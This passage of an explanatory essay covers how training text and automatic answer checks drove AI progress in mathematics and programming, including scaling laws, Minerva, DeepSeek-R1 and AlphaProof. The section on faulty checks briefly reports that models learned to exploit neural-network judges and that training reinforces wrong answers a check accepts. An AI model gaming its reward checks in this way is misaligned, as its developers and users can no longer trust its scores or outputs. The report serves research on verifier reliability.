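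*N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Some loss, *E*, would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. *A* and *B* set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* determine how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

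With these constants, the data term shrinks as follows.

| Training tokens (D) | D^0.28 | Data term (410.7 divided by D^0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 331 | 1.24 |
| 10 billion | 631 | 0.65 |
| 100 billion | 1,202 | 0.34 |
| 1 trillion | 2,291 | 0.18 |

Each tenfold increase in text nearly halves the data term. Because the loss is a logarithm, a data term of 1.24 means that the shortage of text alone cuts the probability the model gives the correct next token to about 29% of what it would otherwise be, taking a geometric average. At a trillion tokens, the figure is about 84%. The returns diminish quickly. The first 9 billion extra tokens lower the loss by 0.59, while the last 900 billion lower it by only 0.16.

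The formula suggested that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By their formula, the smaller size raises the loss by about 0.03 and the extra text lowers it by about 0.09.

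Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. This result beat the Hypermind forecast for 2022. Gopher had already passed the forecast by a few points, but the change of recipe accounts for most of the gap between the forecast and Chinchilla's score. Both models were trained with the same amount of compute, so extra compute can't explain the improvement over Gopher. A few technical differences in training may have contributed, including a better method of adjusting the parameters.

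Later researchers have corrected the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded the exponents enough to distort its predictions. With their values (B = 2,085 and b = 0.366), the data term falls from 1.06 at a billion tokens to 0.085 at a trillion. Both token counts lie outside the range of the original experiments, so neither pair of figures is exact. The recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that it still holds if the reported model sizes are off by up to 15%.

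Several papers have questioned the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible statistical methods fit the Chinchilla data better. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula predicts the loss of larger training runs poorly, and the error grows with the gap in computing power. *Skaling* (2026) attributes this error to the assumption that model size and text contribute separately. Adding one exponent that links them cuts the error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. These results don't cast doubt on the general finding that more text lowers the loss, with diminishing returns.

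Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict when a model will acquire a given skill. The loss is an average over all the text, and only a small share of tokens depends on algebra, so a model could become much better at algebra while its loss hardly changed. Skills that take many steps can also appear suddenly. If a problem takes 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will solve the problem about 12% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99% per step raises that to about 82%.

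Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on a collection of mathematics exercises, but it scored lower on MMLU's college mathematics questions, with 32% to Gopher's 37%. There are only about 100 of these questions, so the difference may be chance. Still, a forecaster in 2021 who knew the scaling law would also have needed a way to convert a loss into a score on MATH.

### Minerva

Minerva, the Google model that overtook the Hypermind forecasts for MATH, is the best example of learning mathematics from text alone. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers started with PaLM, a general language model that Google had already trained in three sizes, and continued next-token prediction on mathematical text. They collected 17.5 billion tokens from web pages containing formulas and 21 billion from scientific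 preprints. Their software removed most of the web formatting but kept the mathematical notation, so the training text contained complete formulas.

When testing the model, the researchers put four other problems with worked solutions before each question. The most likely continuation of such a text is another worked solution, so the model writes out its steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so it can use intermediate results instead of producing the final answer all at once.

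They also used majority voting. The largest model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness, and a program chose the most common final answer without needing an answer key. Correct solutions tend to agree with each other, while wrong ones tend to differ because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
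|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

At the largest size, mathematical text added about 25 points and voting added about 17. These gains are not fully separate, because voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one, which would have happened less often with PaLM. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the worked examples contributed, because the prompt stayed the same throughout.

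The smallest Minerva did better on MATH than the largest PaLM, which had about 60 times as many parameters. This is strong evidence that progress on MATH did not come only from making models bigger. Size still helped, and the largest model gained about twice as many points from training on mathematical text as the smallest.

The benefit was much smaller on GSM8k, a set of school word problems in everyday English, where the largest model rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%. Perhaps general text had already taught PaLM most of what these problems require. The text helped the smaller models more, raising their scores by 12 to 19 points.

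Minerva used no reinforcement learning from checked answers. A program compared its final answers with an answer key only to calculate its score. Further training on the practice problems that come with MATH did not improve Minerva, though the same training helped PaLM a good deal. This suggests that Minerva had already learned from its mathematical text whatever such training could teach.

The forecasts would have been too low even without voting. With one solution per problem, Minerva scored 33.6%, already above the forecast for 2024. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, which OpenAI already offered to the public. It scored 19.1%, well above the forecast for 2022. The published record of 6.9% therefore understated what existing models could do by the middle of 2022.

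A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the researchers read a sample of solutions from the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model, about 8% of those with the right answer had faulty reasoning. For the hardest problems, the share was about 30%. Minerva's true ability was therefore somewhat lower than its score.

In another respect, the score understated what the model had learned. Given 256 attempts, the same model reached the right answer at least once on 84.5% of the problems. Some of these were lucky guesses, but the researchers estimated that it found a sound solution to more than 68%. Majority voting picked the right answer for only 43.4%. The model could often produce a good solution even when its most common answer was wrong, and training on checked answers later took advantage of this.

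### Public code

Much of the code published online has English comments explaining what each part does. These comments gave models ready-made pairs of English and code, like the pairs of translated text that Halevy and colleagues had credited for the success of machine translation. OpenAI built its 2021 model Codex by further training a language model on public code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Codex solved 28.8% of a new set of short programming exercises with one attempt at each. GPT-3, a much larger model with general training, solved none.

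As with Minerva, a small model trained on relevant text beat a far larger one that wasn't. The exercises came with tests, but these were used to grade Codex's programs. Codex was trained mainly by predicting code that people had written.

Scaling laws give no reason to think code is a special kind of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on GitHub code and again found that developers should increase model size and training text in nearly equal proportions. Their model, Chinchilla, predicted code more easily than ordinary web pages, needing about 0.34 bits of information per byte for GitHub files and 0.67 for web pages. This doesn't mean writing a correct program is half as hard as writing a web page, because programs are full of easy-to-predict repeated names and stock phrases.

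### How often does the text have to mention something?

If models learn tasks from text, they should do better on questions whose contents appear in it more often. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues tested this with arithmetic and unit conversion in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). They used models whose training text was public and counted how often the numbers in each question appeared in it. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Someone who had fully learned to multiply would show no such gap. But part of the gap may arise because small and round numbers are both more common and easier to multiply.

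In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted, for each of a set of factual questions, the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters were much more accurate when there were many such documents. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers retrained a model without some of them, and its accuracy on the matching questions fell. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about them competitively. Letting the model look up relevant documents was more promising.

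Frequency can also affect how well a model does a task that has a fixed procedure. In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the steps are the same in both cases. GPT-4 was apparently relying partly on patterns in what people usually write.

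These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, but later work suggests that models still struggle with rare facts. In a review of the research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge. *CoLoTa* (2025) tests whether the weakness extends beyond recall, using questions that require commonsense reasoning about obscure people and things. *Memory Dial* (2026) varied how strongly models were pushed to memorise their training text. Rare passages were harder to memorise at every setting, although they gained the most from stronger pressure to memorise.

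By contrast, *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) found no correlation between how often a verb occurred in pretraining text and how well a model could tell when the verb was a metaphor. The researchers had left these verbs out of the model's training for that task. The model scored 0.67 on them and 0.82 on verbs it had practised, where guessing earns 0.50. It had apparently learned something about metaphor from other verbs and could apply it to these.

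A model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so its training text has to contain that birthday. But a method for solving equations appears in many textbooks, and a model can apply it to an equation that appears in none of them. Someone forecasting AI progress in mathematics should therefore care more about how much text explains the methods than about whether the exact problems are online. However, the arithmetic and cipher results suggest that models may still apply a method less reliably to unfamiliar material.

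### Had the models already seen the test questions?

A simpler explanation for high scores is contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the training text. If Minerva had memorised the solutions to MATH, its score would be weak evidence that it can do mathematics. Some of the problems are online, so Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation.

Minerva's developers took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the largest majorities among its sampled answers, since these were the most likely to have been memorised. They searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar text, read the 250 closest matches, and found none of the problems. The search did not cover the general text that PaLM had trained on earlier, so it can't rule out contamination completely.

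The researchers also rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, changing either the wording or the numbers. If the model had memorised the answers, it should have done clearly worse on the new versions, but it didn't. Twenty problems is a small sample, but it was probably enough to reveal whether memorisation explained the whole score.

Finally, they compared the model's correct solutions with the official ones. Only 160 of the 5,000 test problems had a correct solution that closely matched the official text, and these solutions tended to be short, so some would match by chance. Even if the model had memorised all 160, removing them would lower its score by only about 3 points.

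New examinations are better evidence because their questions can't have been online for long. Minerva's largest version scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam from May 2022, and the 62-billion-parameter version scored 57%, which was the average for Polish candidates in 2021. Google published these results a month after the exam, so the questions were probably too recent to be in the training text. The International Mathematical Olympiad also sets new problems every year, so models can't have earned their gold-medal scores in 2025 by memorising that year's solutions.

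These checks would miss a weaker kind of memorisation. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 had not memorised its arithmetic, because exact phrases such as two particular numbers followed by an equals sign rarely appeared in its training text. Razeghi and colleagues replied that much simpler patterns affect accuracy, including how often a single number appears. Minerva's solutions likewise relied on remembered square roots and trigonometric identities. Students also rely on remembered facts, and solutions that use them can still be correct, but a score on familiar material may overstate how well a model will do when the numbers or the subject are unusual.

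## How does an automatic check of answers make a task trainable?

Google used an answer key only to grade Minerva. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers use an answer key or another verifier during training, so nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that depend on this method.

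### From a score to a change in the model

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In each round, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming contest problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded attempts for using the right format, but the example below leaves out that reward.

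The next step is to compare each attempt with the others at the same question. DeepSeek did this with a quantity known as the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and advantages further from zero have a stronger effect.

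| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success has a strong effect on training, and so does a rare failure. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight succeed. A question is therefore useful only while the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others.

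DeepSeek's formula also limits how much the model can change. One limit, called clipping, leaves out any change in an attempt's probability beyond a set factor, up or down. The other is a small penalty for differing from an earlier copy of the model.

Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, because the program checks only the final answer. If a page of good reasoning ends in a slip that makes the answer wrong, training makes the good reasoning less likely too, and if the model makes a mistake but reaches the right answer by luck, training makes the mistake more likely. The method works because, over a large number of attempts, good steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. DeepSeek's 10,400 rounds add up to about 5.3 million attempts, far more than people could have marked.

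### Why the base model has to succeed sometimes

If a model's pass rate on a question is *p*, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^8, which is very small when the model almost never answers the question correctly.

| Pass rate | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
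| 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Blind guessing would earn a pass rate of 0.1% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed blindly would learn nothing from more than 99% of its groups of eight attempts, and in the rest, training would strengthen a lucky guess.

Pretraining lifts the pass rate out of this range. DeepSeek started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. This model scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because that text contained a large amount of mathematics and code. So in this case, training on checkable answers depended on abundant text, although the two are separate causes of progress.

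DeepSeek also found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Its base model may therefore have indirectly learned some of its mathematics from other AI systems before its own practice began.

### What happens when the check is wrong

A check that seems accurate on easy problems can be poor on hard ones. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If 1% of a model's 10,000 answers are right, the check accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers are right. If 50% are right, the same check accepts 5,000 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so about 98% of the accepted answers are right.

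The damage also depends on which wrong answers pass. If the errors are random, a right answer in this example is still 50 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so training favours right answers on average, though with more noise. If one kind of wrong answer always passes, training makes that kind more common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, lists the structure of the errors among the factors that determine how training turns out. The model's initial behaviour matters too, because a model that never produces the kind of wrong answer that passes can't learn to exploit the check. DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of a neural network to judge answers to reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit neural-network judges during long training.

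A reliable check can take a lot of preparation. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that competition mathematics is easy to check only with an answer key. Without one, checking a bare final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. The model won't have the key in the real exam, so training is useful only if practice on problems with known answers carries over to new ones.

Programming contest sites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test inputs. It then used submissions known to be correct to remove faulty tests, and kept tests that caught the errors in submissions known to be wrong. The finished check ran automatically, but building it required thousands of problems written by people and other people's attempts to solve them.

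### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained two models with this method. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without first having it imitate worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with majority voting. The main model, DeepSeek-R1, went through several more training stages, some of which used human preferences and human-edited examples.

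DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because it started from the same base model but received more conventional further training. That training also included some reinforcement learning, so the table compares two ways of continuing from the same pretraining.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
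| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 68.0% | 66.4% | 63.7% |

Scores on mathematics and programming contests rose a great deal, while scores on Chinese factual questions fell slightly. Pretraining can't explain the difference, since all three models shared the same base model. The lack of progress on factual questions is unsurprising, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

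The results on SWE-bench Verified and IF-Eval are more informative, because a program can check the answers on both. They suggest that a verifier makes no difference to a skill until a developer trains the model with it. SWE-bench Verified checks answers with software tests, yet R1-Zero beat V3 by only about one point. DeepSeek says it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because these tests take a long time to run, which slows training. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum number of words. R1-Zero did far worse on it than V3, and worse than the base model's 58.6%, because its training rewarded correct answers in a set format and not obedience to instructions in general.

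During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples, and the word "wait" became much more common in its reasoning. Part of the improvement depended on the longer answers. The score jumped after about 8,200 rounds, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

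The 2024 problems were public before DeepSeek finished training, so contamination could have raised those scores. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1's training, DeepSeek-R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, compared with 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.2 for human participants.

### AlphaProof

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, removes this difficulty with a small program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A lucky guess can't pass this check, and nobody needs to know a proof in advance. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof.

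AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. A weak program that plays a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, so it gets useful feedback from the first game. A mathematics problem does not get easier when the solver is weak, so a weak solver may get no such feedback. Mathematics also has no single starting point, like the opening position in chess, from which self-play can reach everything else, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of separate problems. A program could therefore learn a newly invented board game from the check alone, but olympiad mathematics needs more preparation.

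The researchers first pretrained a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. They then trained it on about 300,000 individual proof steps written by people, and after that it practised on its own. Another language model supplied the practice problems by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which produced about 80 million formal statements. A mistranslation did little harm, because the result was still a precise claim that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

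AlphaProof proposes a proof step, and Lean carries it out if it is valid and returns what remains to be proved. A search program then explores the most promising continuations. AlphaProof loses one point for each step, which encourages short proofs. The main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof can continue training during the test. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them. The next table gives its results on past olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The olympiad problems exclude geometry, which Lean's library covered poorly.

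| Computing used per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved. Christiano had been most confident that machines would fail on that kind of problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems earned 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. According to Google DeepMind (2024), gold required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

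AlphaProof had advantages that contestants don't have. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days of computing for each one it solved. Some problems ask contestants to find an answer before proving it, so the researchers had a general language model suggest hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were both in combinatorics. On past olympiads, with the most computing, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Lean checks a combinatorics proof just as strictly as an algebra proof, so the quality of the check can't explain the gap. Either the practice problems were less useful for combinatorics, or the proofs were harder for AlphaProof to find.

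Lean doesn't need an answer key, so it can also check solutions to problems that nobody has solved before. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a later system had attempted 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

### Verifier's law

In July 2025, Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* made a general claim about the importance of checking. Wei starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and someone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years.

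According to Wei's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable.

| Property | Requirement | Contest mathematics with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | People agree on which solutions are good | Yes |
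| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds at most | Yes |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at the same time | Yes |
| Low noise | The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution | Mostly, though lucky guesses pass |
| Continuous reward | The check can rank solutions by quality | No, an answer is right or wrong |

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy gave three conditions for practising a task: the system must be able to start a new attempt (resettable), make many attempts (efficient), and have each one scored automatically (rewardable). Unlike Wei's list, these conditions cover how practical it is to make an attempt. For example, it is easy to check whether a program has booked the right flight, but a developer can't have it buy and cancel a million real tickets. A simulated booking site would solve this problem.

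Both accounts fit the results described above. Slow software tests held back DeepSeek's training on real software problems, as Wei's second property and Karpathy's second condition would predict. But Wei's law is hard to test as written. "Proportional" implies measurable quantities, and Wei gives no unit for either verifiability or ease of training. If a check takes one second instead of two, the law doesn't predict whether training becomes twice as easy or hardly changes. It also gives no way to compare a task with a fast but noisy check to one with a slow but accurate check.

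The condition "possible to solve" could make the law circular. Finding the two prime factors of a 1,000-digit number clearly has the first four properties, and a computer can check an answer by multiplication in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on ordinary computers, though, and few people expect an AI system to find them soon. Wei could exclude this task as not possible to solve, but if "possible" means possible for AI, the law is only that AI will solve the easily checked tasks that it can solve. A forecaster would still need a way to tell in advance which tasks those are.

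A model's initial success rate can decide whether it learns anything at all, but neither list includes it. Wei's fifth property helps when that rate is low. If eight programs all fail but pass different numbers of tests, a graded reward still ranks them, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that right-or-wrong rewards made training unstable on newly generated arithmetic questions because the model so rarely succeeded. Factoring allows no graded reward, because checking a wrong factor doesn't show how close it was.

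Wei supports his law by observing that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that these are easy to check. But he also notes that benchmarks that are hard to check would struggle to become popular. His more direct argument is that neural networks learn most when developers can make many updates and each one carries a lot of information.

Karpathy has since put more weight on the choices AI companies make. In a 2026 talk quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he says that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever the labs put into training. His example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. The commentary interprets him as believing that AI will eventually automate everything, in an order determined mainly by how easy each task is to check. This claim is weaker than Wei's, and a forecaster who accepted it would still need to know which checkable tasks the companies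 intended to train on.

### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power can bring it out. If reinforcement learning only draws on abilities the base model already has, those abilities limit what a check can achieve, but if the training also builds new ones, a good check could take a model well beyond anything it could do after pretraining.

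Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more common, the trained model should do better than its base model at one attempt, but the base model should catch up when both get hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the training in their study often raised pass@1 but did not widen the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it.

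Training can make a model better at some problems while narrowing the range it can solve. Suppose, hypothetically, that a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 0.5%. Over 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve A at least once and has a 72% chance of solving B. During training, the model has many successes on A and few on B, so its pass rate on A rises to 60% while its pass rate on B falls to zero.

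| | One attempt (average of A and B) | 256 attempts (average of A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.75% | 86% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

Benchmarks usually report the score for a single attempt, so the training could raise scores quickly even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right. For example, a developer who turned Minerva's occasional successes into regular ones would have beaten most forecasts without giving the model any new ability.

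With large numbers of attempts, though, a base model may catch up on some problems it can't really solve, because the results count all right answers, including lucky guesses, and ignore the reasoning. On an AIME problem, 256 independent blind guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time, and 1,000 would include it about 63% of the time.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so training on the whole problem will rarely produce anything to reward. Training on the separate steps will produce plenty of successes, and if each step reaches 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly claims that practice on simple subtasks the model can already do lets it combine them into long solutions that the base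 model did not produce. Whether such a solution counts as a new ability depends on how rarely the base model would have found it. At 50% per step, the base model would have found it in a few thousand attempts, so one could say it already had the ability. At 10% per step, it would need about ten billion attempts, and calling that an existing ability has little practical meaning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts that standard training learns nothing from problems where all the model's attempts fail, which are the problems at the edge of its ability. It argues that training needs extra structure to get past them, such as a sequence of problems that leads up to the hard ones. On this view, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from one way of using a verifier and might not apply to others.

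### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by rewarding its answers at random instead of checking them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. If most of the gain appears without any information about which answers are right, the verifier can't have taught the model much mathematics in that experiment.

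Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations.

One explanation is that clipping affects some outputs more than others. Random rewards should push good and bad attempts equally on average, but uneven clipping can make the updates strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason by writing program code, and doing this more often apparently helped it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that updates with clipping and random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are and don't use any information in the rewards.

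Another explanation is contamination. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest correctly for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen had evidently seen many of these problems before, so any change that made it recall them more readily would raise its score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this idea on its new arithmetic questions, which Qwen can't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random and incorrect rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

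*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes the role of contamination because none of the datasets used in its experiments are among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But that list wouldn't reveal copies of the same problems on ordinary web pages. The argument also covers only the practice problems, while the completion test shows that Qwen had seen the test problems.

The third explanation is that stronger models benefit more, whatever family they come from. Its supporters calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and report gains from random rewards in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also finds effects outside the Qwen family. The researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on meaningless strings of tokens and gave rewards by coin toss. The outcome depended sharply on whether the nonsense followed an instruction to solve a mathematics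 problem and show the reasoning. A Qwen model and a Llama model showed the same pattern. The paper argues that the instruction prompts useful behaviour, which even random updates can sometimes reinforce, making a dormant ability easier to use.

*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. But the studies agree that results on a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. This weakens part of the evidence for verifiers, since many papers have measured their gains on MATH-500 with a Qwen model. It has little effect on the evidence from DeepSeek-R1's result on the 2025 AIME, because those problems were new.

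Some results suggest that training can add new ability. On the new arithmetic questions, Qwen scored higher after training with correct rewards than the untrained model did when the researchers took the best of its 16 attempts. But 16 attempts is a small number in this debate, and a Llama model given the same correct rewards did not pass that mark. AlphaProof offers stronger evidence because Lean rules out lucky answers. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 steps of search per problem, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach this level even with far more search. AlphaProof also had 80 million practice problems of varying difficulty, which may have given it the gradual path to hard problems that standard training lacks.

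## Do tasks with plentiful data and automatic checks really advance faster?

Minerva improved at mathematics by training on text, and DeepSeek-R1 improved by trying problems and having its answers checked, so both data and checks can improve a model. These results don't show whether data and checks explain which tasks advanced quickly. If they do, AI should have advanced fastest on tasks with both plentiful data and an exact automatic check, and slowest on tasks with neither. The table lists seven well-known cases.

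| Task | Data made by people | Exact automatic check | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 159 gigabytes of Python code for Codex (2021) | Program tests | 29% of short exercises in 2021, 81% of real software problems in 2025 |
| Competition mathematics | 38.5 billion tokens for Minerva (2022) | Answer key | 7% on MATH in 2021, a perfect olympiad score in 2026 |
| Translation | 36 million sentence pairs in a standard English–French collection (2016) | None | Large improvement in 2016 |
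| Image generation | 250 million captioned images for DALL-E (2021) | None | Rapid from 2021 |
| Go | 160,000 games for AlphaGo (2016), none for AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules of the game | Weak programs for decades, superhuman by 2017 |
| Formal theorem proving | Small libraries of proofs | Proof checker | Slow from 1956, three olympiad problems solved in 2024 |
| Household robotics | About a million recorded robot movements (2023) | Rarely | 12% of household tasks in 2026 |

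Programming and competition mathematics have plentiful data and automatic checks, and both advanced quickly, as the explanation predicts. But they can't show whether either advantage would have been enough alone. The other five cases are more informative because each lacks at least one of them.

### An exact check without much data

The rules of Go have always provided a perfect check of who won. Programmers wrote the first Go programs in the 1960s, yet in 1998 a strong amateur gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won. So an automatic check was not enough for fast progress. Progress was also slow on another checkable task, classifying the altered images of adversarial CIFAR-10, which was part of the Hypermind contest.

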